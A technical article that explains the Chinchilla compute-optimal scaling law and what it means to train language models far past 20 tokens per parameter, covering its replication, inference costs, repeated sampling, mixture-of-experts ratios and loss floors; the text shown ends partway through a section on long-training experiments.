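# Training language models far beyond the Chinchilla optimum: effects on loss, new abilities and forecasts

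## Compute-optimal training and what it means to exceed it

The Chinchilla scaling law is a formula that predicts a language model's performance from its size and the amount of text it is trained on. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind published it in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), and it is named after Chinchilla, the model they built to test it. A given amount of computing power can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot of it. Developers use the law mainly to find the balance that gives the most accurate model, which is roughly 20 pieces of text for each adjustable number in the model. Many developers now deliberately use far more text than that ratio, mostly because small models are cheaper to run.

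### Parameters, tokens, compute and loss

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens and measured in nats. A model that typically gives the true next token a probability of 13.5% has a loss of 2 nats.

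Compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that training takes. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked out a shortcut that researchers still use. Running one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so

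C ≈ 6ND.

Hoffmann and colleagues checked this shortcut against a detailed count of training compute for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the two never differed by more than about 10%. The shortcut also implies that a model with half as many parameters can train on twice as many tokens with the same compute.

### The law and the 20-to-1 rule

The law has three terms:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

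E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for an infinitely large model with infinite training text. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable, even to an ideal predictor. A/N^α is the penalty for finite size: a model with N parameters falls short of the ideal however long it trains. B/D^β is the penalty for training on a finite number of tokens, D. A and B set how large the penalties are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. With exponents around 0.35, doubling the parameters removes a little over a fifth of the size penalty, and doubling the tokens removes about the same share of the data penalty. The formula assumes that the two penalties add. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) get a closer fit by letting size and data interact, and their fit gives a different optimal ratio of tokens to parameters.

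Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated in three ways how best to divide a compute budget between parameters and tokens. First, they trained each size of model for four different lengths and recorded which model had the lowest loss at each amount of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes on each, and estimated which size gave the lowest loss for each budget. Third, they fitted the formula above to the final losses of all the models. They estimated that the optimal model size grows as C to the power 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 respectively, and the optimal number of tokens as C to the power 0.50, 0.51 and 0.54. Parameters and tokens should therefore grow at about the same rate.

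This overturned earlier advice. Kaplan and colleagues had put the exponents at 0.73 for size and 0.27 for text, so a tenfold budget called for a model 5.5 times larger but only 1.8 times more text. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of the difference to Kaplan using the same training length and learning-rate schedule for all models, which made short runs look worse than they needed to. Different ways of counting parameters also contributed. According to *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers the network can use, while Hoffmann and colleagues counted every parameter.

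If parameters and training tokens grow at the same rate, their ratio stays constant. The first method gave 20.2 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters, 205 billion for 10 billion, and 21.2 trillion for 1 trillion. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter comes from these estimates.

The team tested the rule by comparing a new model, Chinchilla, with DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, barely one token per parameter. The three methods put the best size for Gopher's compute budget between 40 and 70 billion parameters, so the team trained Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher, and 65.1% against 54.4% on a selection of tasks from BIG-bench, another test collection. It also predicted text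 better on every part of the Pile, a standard collection of documents, though the team warned that some of the test material may have leaked into its training text, which was four times as large as Gopher's. Chinchilla also had a better optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), so the gain may not all come from the new balance of parameters and tokens, and two models are a small sample at that scale. Still, a model a quarter of Gopher's size did better on nearly every test with about the same training compute, which is hard to reconcile with the older advice.

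### The replication

The third method in the 2022 paper, a fitted formula, gave different results from the other two, a problem that came to light two years later. For a model of 67 billion parameters, the recommended amount of training data was 1.5 trillion tokens under the first method and 4.1 trillion under the third.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) looked for the reason in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 245 runs from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the original paper's figures. They excluded five outliers with very few tokens per parameter and fitted the same formula to the rest.

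| Fit | E | A | α | B | β | Optimal tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | about 70 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 | about 20 |

The corrected fit agrees with the first two methods and with the way the team trained Chinchilla. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the error to two causes. The 2022 paper rounded the exponents to 0.34 and 0.28, and rounding β to 0.28 inflates the text penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. More seriously, the original team averaged the fitting errors over runs instead of summing them, and their fitting program stopped before it reached the best values, as a lead author of the 2022 paper confirmed. The same fault explains the paper's error bars, which are so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

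The corrected fit still supports the 20-to-1 rule, but its coefficients differ from the published ones. The difference matters for overtraining because the two fits diverge when text is plentiful. At 15 trillion tokens, the 2022 coefficients put the loss due to limited training text at about 0.07 nats, while the corrected ones put it at about 0.03. Extrapolating with the old coefficients therefore overstates how much more text can still reduce the loss.

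The corrected formula also shows why Gopher had a higher loss than Chinchilla. Gopher's size penalty is 0.050 nats and its text penalty is 0.132, for a total of 0.182, while Chinchilla's penalties are 0.081 and 0.075, for a total of 0.156. A compute budget is best divided when one per cent more parameters would lower the loss by the same amount as one per cent more tokens, or αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Chinchilla is close to that balance, but for Gopher, one per cent more tokens would have lowered the loss almost three times as much as one per cent more parameters.

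*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the optimal ratio stays near 20 tokens per parameter under three possible ways of counting the original models' parameters, which differ by up to 15%. The ratio is less certain when extrapolated to larger runs, and Besiroglu and colleagues' fit allows anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter at 10^26 FLOP or more. It also varies with the data and the fitting method. Meta, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), called its model of 405 billion parameters approximately compute-optimal at 15.6 trillion tokens, or 39 per parameter. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, refitted Meta's small runs and concluded that the valley-finding method had overestimated the optimal number of tokens by about 60%. At a fixed budget that also makes the model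 too small, so the ratio comes out about two and a half times too high, and the corrected figure would be around 15.

Yet the mistake would have wasted only 6.5% of the training budget, because loss changes little near the optimum. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) likewise found, in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, that ratios from 10 to 80 tokens per parameter gave models close to the best attainable for their compute. A ratio of 20 is best read as the middle of a broad range, and "overtraining" is best reserved for ratios well above it.

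### Three ways to use more compute

Suppose a developer has 100 times the compute that went into Chinchilla. There are three quite different things to do with it.

| Use of the extra compute | Parameters | Tokens processed | Distinct tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) More text, same model size | 70 billion | 140 trillion | 140 trillion | 2,000 |
| (b) Same text, larger model | 7 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 0.2 |
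| (b) Same text, 100 passes | 70 billion | 140 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2,000 |
| (c) Larger budget, divided optimally | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 14 trillion | 20 |

With more text for a model of the same size, only the text penalty shrinks. The size penalty stays where it was, and the loss approaches a floor that the size of the model sets. This is overtraining in the proper sense. (It has nothing to do with overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text and gets worse on new text.)

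A developer with more compute but no more text has to enlarge the model or repeat the text. Enlarging the model lowers the ratio of tokens to parameters towards Gopher's, whereas overtraining raises it. Repeating the text increases the number of tokens processed, as overtraining does, but the Chinchilla law does not cover repetition because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to runs of less than one pass through their data. In *InfoLaw*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 1.2 billion parameters on mixtures with repeated documents. When they extended a conventional scaling curve from those runs to larger models, it predicted lower losses than those models reached.

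A larger compute budget, divided optimally between parameters and tokens, reduces both penalties. Parameters and tokens each grow with the square root of compute, so 100 times the compute requires only 10 times the text.

Czech and colleagues describe deliberate overtraining as typical for small and medium-sized production models, while the largest models in a family often stay near the optimum. For example, Meta trained the smaller Llama 3 models for much longer than is compute-optimal.

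### The overtraining factor

For the case of more text at a fixed size, it helps to have a single number. The overtraining factor m is the number of tokens per parameter divided by 20:

m = D / (20N).

A model with m = 1 follows the Chinchilla rule, and one with m = 100 has been trained on 2,000 tokens per parameter. People confuse two interpretations of m.

One way to measure overtraining is to compare a model with a Chinchilla-optimal model of the same size. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with N parameters trains on 20N tokens, which takes 6 × N × 20N = 120N² FLOP. A model overtrained by a factor of m trains on m times as many tokens, so it takes m times as much compute, or 120mN² FLOP. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) uses this definition and calls m the "overtraining multiplier".

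The other definition compares the overtrained model with the best model for the compute it actually used. That best model has N* parameters, where 120N*² = 120mN², so N* = √m × N. The overtrained model is therefore √m times smaller than the optimum for its budget and is trained on √m times as many tokens. Gadre and colleagues define m this way, as do Liu and colleagues, who work with factors of 3.6 and 25. The two definitions give the same m if the optimal ratio is the same at every budget, and somewhat different values if it changes.

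The smallest of Meta's original Llama 3 models has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. That is 1,875 tokens per parameter, so m ≈ 94. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model of this size would have been trained on 160 billion tokens, requiring 7.7 × 10^21 FLOP. Its training took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, 94 times as much. The square root of 94 is about 9.7, so the compute-optimal model for that budget would have had about 77 billion parameters and been trained on 1.55 trillion tokens. By the corrected law, the loss is 2.02 nats for the 8-billion-parameter model and 1.97 for the 77-billion-parameter model.

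That 77-billion-parameter model is nearly the same as Chinchilla. A model that is "94 times past Chinchilla" in one sense used only about a fifth more compute than Chinchilla did.

Published factors also need some care because they are not all calculated with the same divisor. The Decoder's *Current LLMs "undertrained by a factor of maybe 100-1000X or more"* puts the same 8-billion-parameter model at 75 times the Chinchilla amount. That figure assumes an optimum of 200 billion tokens, or 25 per parameter, as given in Interconnects' *Llama 3*. A larger slip occurs in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026), which puts Llama-2-7B, trained on 2 trillion tokens, at about 290 times the recommended ratio. But 290 is roughly the model's number of tokens per parameter, and dividing it by 20 gives m ≈ 14. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) does include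 this division in its figure of 17.5 for OLMo-7B, so the two models are close together even though their published figures differ more than tenfold.

The Decoder's headline comes from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who took the Llama 3 result as a sign that most models were undertrained by a factor of 100 to 1,000 or more. His claim is about training models of a given size on more text, not about larger compute budgets. Meta's 405-billion-parameter model used about 65 times Chinchilla's compute but has an overtraining factor of only about 2, while the 8-billion-parameter model used 1.2 times Chinchilla's compute and has a factor of 94. Training stays compute-optimal at any budget if developers divide the budget optimally between model size and text, so "orders of magnitude above Chinchilla" is meaningful only if one specifies whether it refers to total compute or to the amount of text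 relative to model size.

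## Why developers train past the optimum, and how far they go

Hoffmann and colleagues worked out how to get the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Their Chinchilla calculation leaves out the cost of running the model, which the developer pays every time someone uses it. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so a developer who expects heavy use can save money overall by training a smaller model for longer.

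### Adding the cost of use

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, turned the problem around. They fixed the loss and looked for the N and D that reach it with the least compute over the model's whole life:

minimise 6ND + 2NS, while keeping L(N, D) at the chosen value.

S is the number of tokens the model processes for its users, counting both prompts and answers. Each one takes 2N operations, compared with 6N in training, because using a model requires only the forward pass. Serving therefore takes as much compute as training once S reaches 3D.

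With serving included, the balance condition αA/N^α = βB/D^β becomes

αA/N^α = (1 + S/3D) × βB/D^β.

Adding one per cent more parameters now increases the compute needed for serving as well as training, so it has to lower the loss by more to be worthwhile. If a model will serve three times as many tokens as it trained on, the factor in brackets is 2, and the best model is correspondingly smaller. The equations have no neat algebraic solution, so Sardana and colleagues solved them numerically.

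Their main example is a developer who wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on more text instead saves 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP, or 17% of the total. The 2022 coefficients, which they used, reproduce this to within a percentage point:

| | 13 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 0.62 trillion | 1.33 trillion |
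| Training compute (FLOP) | 4.8 × 10^22 | 5.6 × 10^22 |
| Compute to serve 2 trillion tokens (FLOP) | 5.2 × 10^22 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| Total (FLOP) | 10.0 × 10^22 | 8.4 × 10^22 |

The smaller model takes more compute to train but makes up the difference after serving about 0.6 trillion tokens. The larger model in this example has 47 tokens per parameter, not 20, because the 2022 formula had the fitting error described earlier. With the corrected coefficients and a 20-to-1 starting point, the 7-billion-parameter model needs only about 0.58 trillion training tokens and the saving rises to about 28%, so the correction strengthens the argument in this case.

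The more a model will be used, the stronger the case for making it smaller and training it on more data. To match the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model that will serve 10 trillion tokens, Sardana and colleagues recommend 13.6 billion parameters and 2.84 times the data, or roughly 350 training tokens per parameter. This saves 28% of total compute. To match a 7-billion-parameter model that will serve only 100 billion tokens, they recommend 6 billion parameters and 1.18 times the data.

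All of this assumes that the developer can forecast demand before training begins and that demand does not depend on the model's size. But a smaller model may attract more use because it responds faster.

Counting operations also understates the cost of serving. Training typically uses 40–60% of a chip's peak arithmetic speed, but generating text can use as little as 1%, because the model produces tokens one at a time and the chip spends most of its time fetching parameters from memory. Sardana and colleagues redid the calculation in money. They assumed that chips run at 50% of peak speed when training and reading prompts and at 1% when generating answers, and that serving uses cheaper chips with lower-precision arithmetic. At 2 trillion served tokens, a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model uses 1.3% more compute than the model of equal quality that needs the least compute, but costs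 36% more than the cheapest model of that quality. The 1% figure describes small batches of requests, so the savings from choosing the cheapest model shrink for a provider with enough traffic to process many requests together.

The balance condition can also be used in reverse, to calculate how much use would justify a given training run. By the corrected law, 15 trillion training tokens are optimal for Llama 3 8B if its users run about 190 trillion tokens through it. Under the utilisation figures above, with prompts of 70 tokens and answers of 215, the break-even point in money is closer to 5 trillion tokens, before allowing for the cheaper serving hardware. A popular model that anyone can download could conceivably reach either number.

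### Asking a small model several times

A developer can also use a small model's low running cost to sample several answers to the same question. Roberts, Cho and colleagues account for this repeated sampling in their Train-to-Test scaling law, presented in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*. They measure success by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 5% chance of being right on each attempt has a 64% chance of getting at least one right answer in 20 attempts.

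They set one compute budget for training and another, C_inf, for use. A sample costs about 2N operations per token, so the second budget pays for

k = C_inf / 2N

samples. With C_inf at 140 billion operations, the cost of one forward pass through Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters gets one attempt, one with 7 billion gets ten, and one with 700 million gets a hundred.

Roberts and colleagues modelled the benefit in two ways. The first adds a term to the Chinchilla formula:

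L(N, D, k) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ.

L here is the average negative logarithm of pass@k on a set of questions, not the loss on ordinary text. G sets how much worse a single attempt is than unlimited attempts, and γ sets how quickly extra attempts close the gap. Since k depends on N, the new term equals G × (2N/C_inf)^γ, which grows as the model gets larger. For a fixed training budget the best size now satisfies

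αA/N^α = βB/D^β + γG/k^γ.

Extra parameters have to make up for lost attempts as well as lost training text, which pushes the optimum towards smaller models.

The second approach predicts pass@k directly, which requires accounting for how difficulty varies between questions. If a model always gets half the questions right and never gets the other half, its score stays at 50% however often it tries. A calculation that gave every question a 50% chance would predict 99.9% after ten attempts. Roberts and colleagues therefore describe the spread of success rates with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, and use the predicted loss to set its shape.

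They fitted both versions to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, trained on between about 50 million and 120 billion tokens. The test questions came from eight simple tasks, four of them existing benchmarks and four written by other AI models. Under both versions, the best ratio is far above 20 tokens per parameter, and it is higher under the second than the first.

For a stricter test, they fitted the law to only the 85 existing models and used it to predict the scores of 21 overtrained models of their own. The relative error was 2.8% for the first approach and 8.4% for the second. Both approaches somewhat overestimated the overtrained models' performance, which favours the paper's own recommendation.

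The overtrained models still did better on all eight tasks when the team compared actual scores at equal budgets. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, a model with 37 million parameters scored 49.9% with 27 attempts at each question, while one with 455 million scored 27.3% with two. Each model's training budget was 2.56 × 10^19 FLOP, which is about 3,100 tokens per parameter for the small model (m ≈ 156) and 21 for the large one.

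Some of the other wins are weaker evidence. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the scores were 0.14% and 0.07%. On five tasks the comparison model had 901 million parameters, so at this budget it got only about 5 training tokens per parameter and a single attempt.

A more basic difficulty with pass@k is that it counts a success if any attempt is right, even though someone who receives 27 answers still has to find the correct one. A programmer can run tests on each answer and a mathematician can use a proof checker, but no similar tool can pick out the right last word of a story. The case for sampling a small, overtrained model is therefore much stronger for tasks where answers can be checked easily and reliably.

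The advantage persisted after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. On SciQ, another set of science questions, an overtrained model with 149 million parameters reached 56.1%, against 29.0% for a Chinchilla-style model with 901 million. When the team trained only on the answers, the scores were closer, at 66.8% and 57.6%. The best ratio also fell somewhat, which fits other evidence that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune, but stayed well above 20.

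All the models in these experiments had fewer than 1 billion parameters. Roberts and colleagues extend their curves to 10^25 FLOP, about 400,000 times the largest training budget they tested. Their results make a good case for overtraining very small models that will get many attempts, but their forecasts for large models remain untested.

### How far developers have gone

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated in August 2025 that the ratio of training tokens to parameters had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022 among models whose parameters anyone can download. Recent models were trained on about 400 tokens per parameter, roughly 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, Epoch AI counts only the ones in use, which raises the ratio.

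The trend also appears among ordinary models of nearly constant size, so it is not just a result of that choice. In Epoch AI's data, Meta's LLaMA-65B had 22 tokens per parameter in February 2023, and Alibaba's Qwen-72B had 42 that November. Two Qwen-72B successors of about the same size had 96 in June 2024 and 248 in September 2024, so the ratio rose elevenfold in 19 months.

The highest ratios belong to very small models. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens each, according to the model reports quoted in *synthetic pretraining tracker* (2026). That gives 1,125 tokens per parameter for the 32-billion-parameter version and 60,000 for the 0.6-billion-parameter one. The *Nanbeige4-3B Technical Report* (2025), from a Chinese laboratory, reports 23 trillion tokens for a 3-billion-parameter model. Liquid AI, which makes models for phones and other small devices, used even higher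 ratios. It extended the training of an existing 350-million-parameter design from 10 to 28 trillion tokens in *LFM2.5-350M* (2026) and trained a 230-million-parameter model on 19 trillion in *LFM2.5-230M* (2026).

Not all developers have followed the trend toward longer training. On 30 November 2026, the non-profit institute Ai2 released five small research models, described in *Introducing Olmicro*. The largest scored 56.5 on Ai2's collection of tests, while SmolLM3 3B, a similar model trained on more than twice as much text, scored 56.7. Ai2 presents its model as economical with data, but it has the same ratio of training text to parameters as Llama 3 8B, which stood out for its long training in 2024.

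| Model | Released | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | July 2023 | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 286 | 14 |
| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 94 |
| Gemma 3 1B | March 2025 | 1 billion | 2 trillion | 2,000 | 100 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | May 2025 | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 60,000 | 3,000 |
| Nanbeige4-3B | December 2025 | 3 billion | 23 trillion | 7,700 | 380 |
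| LFM2.5-350M | March 2026 | 0.35 billion | 28 trillion | 80,000 | 4,000 |
| LFM2.5-230M | June 2026 | 0.23 billion | 19 trillion | 82,600 | 4,100 |
| Olmicro 275M | November 2026 | 0.275 billion | 0.42 trillion | 1,540 | 77 |
| Olmicro 2.7B | November 2026 | 2.7 billion | 5.07 trillion | 1,880 | 94 |

The Olmicro figures cover the main stage of pre-training, and two later stages add 0.2 trillion tokens to each model. Roberts and colleagues give multiples of 857 for Google's Gemma-7B and 889 for its Gemma 2 9B, but these are tokens per parameter, as with Llama 2 7B. So m is about 43 for Gemma-7B and 44 for Gemma 2 9B.

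Minimizing total compute does not readily explain ratios as high as 80,000 tokens per parameter. By the corrected law, a model like LFM2.5-350M would have to serve about 1,500 trillion tokens to justify its training. One Nvidia H100 chip running at Liquid AI's reported peak of 3.5 billion tokens a day would take around 1,200 years to generate that many. The estimate is very rough, since even Sardana and colleagues' 47 training runs stopped at a ratio of 10,000.

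A simpler explanation is that the device limits the size of the model. Liquid AI lists versions of the 350-million-parameter model that run in 81 megabytes of memory on a Samsung phone and 300 megabytes on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. If a larger model will not fit or will run too slowly, the developer cannot add parameters. Training on more text is then one of the few ways left to improve the model, even if each additional trillion tokens helps only a little.

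Liquid AI's results suggest that longer training helps some abilities much more than others. Between the versions of its model trained on 10 trillion and 28 trillion tokens, the score on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows instructions, rose from 18.2% to 40.7%. The score on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU exam questions, rose only from 19.3% to 20.0%. The company added large-scale reinforcement learning (training by reward) at the same time, which may account for much of the IFBench gain. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-0.8B, with more than twice as many parameters, scored 37.4% on MMLU-Pro. Liquid AI advises against using its model for mathematics, code or creative writing.

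### Mixture-of-experts and distilled models

Using a single ratio of tokens to parameters assumes that a model has a single size. In the models Hoffmann and colleagues studied, every parameter is used to process every token, so N determines both how much the model can store and how much compute each token needs. A mixture-of-experts model separates these two quantities because it contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small component called a router selects a few of them for each token. For example, Liquid AI's *LFM2-8B-A1B* describes a model with 8.3 billion parameters that needs about as much compute per token as an ordinary model with 1.5 billion.

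Such a model has two ratios, one for all its parameters and one for its active parameters, those it uses on a given token. They can differ more than thirtyfold:

| Model | Published | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 22 | 400 |
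| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 15.5 | 484 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | December 2025 | 30 billion | 3.5 billion | 25 trillion | 833 | 7,100 |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 38 | 713 |
| Trinity Large | February 2026 | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 42.5 | 1,300 |
| LFM2.5-8B-A1B | May 2026 | 8.3 billion | about 1.5 billion | 38 trillion | 4,600 | 25,000 |

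The first two rows come from Epoch AI's data and the next two from the *synthetic pretraining tracker*. Arcee gives the figures for its own model in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), and Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-8B-A1B* gives the token count in the last row.

DeepSeek-V3 was trained on almost exactly as much data as the Chinchilla rule recommends for its total parameters, but twenty times as much as the rule recommends for its active parameters. Active parameters are the right count for compute, because 6ND and 2NS both depend on the work done per token. But they understate how much the model can store, so using them in A/N^α would make the size penalty too large. Using total parameters would make it too small, because each token uses only a fraction of them. Finding the proper optimum would require a scaling law that includes both counts and is fitted to mixture-of-experts models.

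The design also weakens the original reason for overtraining, because a developer can make answers cheaper by keeping a large model and activating only some of its parameters, if the serving hardware has enough memory for all of them.

In distillation, a small model learns from a larger model's outputs. Ordinary text shows only which token came next, but a larger model can supply a probability for every possible next token, so the smaller one can learn more from each token of training. The smaller model's 6ND also leaves out the compute used for the larger model. Ai2 excluded distilled models when it compared Olmicro with other models by training compute.

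A milder form of the same problem affects models trained on text that other models wrote. The data prepared for Trinity Large included over 8 trillion synthetic tokens, according to the report quoted in the *synthetic pretraining tracker*, and Nvidia used a Qwen3 model to rephrase web pages for Nemotron 3 Nano. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law to text from the web, books, news and code, so its coefficients and 20-to-1 ratio may not hold for text that a stronger model has rewritten.

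## What happens to loss when a model of fixed size sees ever more text

For a model of fixed size, the Chinchilla formula predicts that training on more text always lowers the loss, but never below a limit that depends on the model's size. Experiments support the prediction that loss keeps falling, up to very high ratios of text to parameters. The limit is much harder to check because no model can be trained on infinite text, and different fits of the formula give quite different values for it.

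### The size floor

To find the limit, hold N constant in L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β and let D grow. The text penalty B/D^β shrinks towards zero and leaves the size floor:

L(N, ∞) = E + A/N^α.

For 8 billion parameters, the corrected coefficients from Besiroglu and colleagues give E = 1.817 and A/N^α = 0.173, so the floor is 1.99 nats. The loss approaches it like this:

| Training tokens | m | Text penalty (nats) | Loss (nats) |
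|---|---|---|---|
| 160 billion | 1 | 0.166 | 2.16 |
| 1.6 trillion | 10 | 0.072 | 2.06 |
| 15 trillion | 94 | 0.032 | 2.02 |
| 160 trillion | 1,000 | 0.013 | 2.00 |
| unlimited | – | 0 | 1.99 |

Going from 160 billion to 15 trillion training tokens takes 94 times the compute and removes 81% of the text penalty. Doubling the text to 30 trillion tokens would double the compute and lower the loss by only 0.007 nats. A model with 13% more parameters, trained on the original 15 trillion tokens, would reach the same loss with only 13% more compute.

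However, the curve never becomes flat, because each tenfold increase in text removes 57% of the remaining text penalty. Observing that loss is still falling therefore does not rule out a floor.

We should expect loss to have a floor, because a finite set of parameters can hold only a finite amount of information. The blog Educating Silicon cites research at Meta that puts a language model's storage capacity at 2 bits per parameter, or 2 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters. That estimate supports expecting a floor but doesn't give its value in nats.

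The formula's estimate of the loss floor is quite uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate a standard error of 0.03 nats for E alone, about as much as the loss of an 8-billion-parameter model can still fall after 15 trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues' original, unrounded coefficients give a floor of 1.87 for the same model, instead of 1.99.

### The smallest model that can match a larger one

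If a model of fixed size can't get below a certain loss, however much text it trains on, then reaching a given loss requires a model of some minimum size. For example, a developer might want to match the loss of a compute-optimal model with N* parameters and D* training tokens by training a smaller model on unlimited text. The smaller model would still need to be at least the minimum size for that loss.

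At the optimum αA/N*^α = βB/D*^β, so the text penalty is α/β times the size penalty, and the two add up to (1 + α/β) × A/N*^α. A model with a share s of the parameters, trained without limit, has no text penalty at all. Its size penalty is s^(−α) × A/N*^α. It therefore matches the larger model when s^(−α) = 1 + α/β, or

s = (1 + α/β)^(−1/α).

N* cancels, so the share is the same for large and small budgets. The corrected exponents give 0.146, or about 15%. A rough estimate agrees, because the two penalties are about equal at the optimum, and a model with no text penalty can therefore have about twice the size penalty and still reach the same loss. With an exponent near 0.35, doubling the size penalty corresponds to about one-seventh of the parameters.

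An 8-billion-parameter model trained on unlimited text would thus reach the same loss as a compute-optimal model with about 55 billion parameters, which would need about 1 trillion tokens and 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Meta used more than twice that much compute to train Llama 3 8B, which by the same law matches the loss of a compute-optimal model with 34 billion parameters. Meta had good reasons to want a small model, but if the law holds, more training could not bring Llama 3 8B's loss below that of the 55-billion-parameter model.

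For models above the minimum size, the number of tokens they need is

D/D* = [1 − (β/α)(s^(−α) − 1)]^(−1/β).

As s falls towards 0.146, the square bracket goes to zero and D grows without limit. The corrected coefficients give these values, each as a multiple of the figure for the compute-optimal model:

| Share of the optimal size | Training tokens | Training compute | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
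| 75% | 1.4 | 1.03 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 1.26 | 5 |
| 40% | 3.9 | 1.6 | 10 |
| 30% | 8.7 | 2.6 | 29 |
| 25% | 18 | 4.5 | 71 |
| 20% | 70 | 14 | 350 |
| 17.5% | 305 | 53 | 1,700 |
| 15% | 67,000 | 10,000 | 440,000 |

Training a model of half the optimal size to the same loss takes about a quarter more compute. Going from 25% of the optimal size to 20% triples the compute required, and slightly smaller models need an impractical amount.

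In *Go smol or go home* (2023), Harm de Vries used the original Chinchilla law to calculate how much extra compute a smaller model needs to reach the same loss. A model half the optimal size needs 20% more training compute, one at 30% needs twice the compute, and one at 25% needs almost three times the compute. He called the region around 30% the "critical model size". In one place he says it is nearly impossible to shrink a model further, but in another he warns readers to treat the figure as the start of diminishing returns, not a hard threshold. The second description fits his curve, which continues smoothly past 30%. With the original coefficients, the size below which no amount of training data would reach the same loss is about 10% of the optimum.

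Educating Silicon redid the calculation in 2024 with the corrected law. Its figures agree closely with the table above for models of moderate size but diverge near the floor. For a model at 15% of the optimal size, it gives almost 600,000 times the compute, while the table gives 10,000 times. The difference comes entirely from rounding the exponents to 0.35 and 0.37. A formula this sensitive to rounding can show that such a model would need an impractical amount of compute, but it can't give a reliable multiple.

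The blog also says that Llama 3 70B should perform like a compute-optimal model of about 260 billion parameters. That figure comes from looking up the model's tokens per parameter, about ten times the Chinchilla ratio, in a column of total tokens. The correct column puts the model at a little under 40% of the optimal size, equivalent to a compute-optimal model of about 190 billion parameters. The same mistake leads Educating Silicon to overstate the extra compute used to train Llama 3 8B. It estimates 10 to 15 times the compute of an equally good compute-optimal model, while the corrected law gives 5.5 times.

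### Experiments with long training

All of these figures come from extending a curve well past the data used to fit it. Sardana and colleagues point out that Hoffmann and colleagues trained almost all their models on at most about 100 tokens per parameter, and de Vries listed the lack of long runs with small models as one weakness of his own analysis.

Gadre and colleagues tested whether the formula holds further out. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three text collections, at ratios from 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. They left out any run that would have needed more text than the collection held. To describe the results, they rewrote the Chinchilla formula in terms of compute C and the ratio M = D/N. (M is therefore 20 times the overtraining factor m.) If α and β are equal, and η is half their common value, the formula becomes

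L = E + (aM^η + bM^(−η)) × C^(−η).

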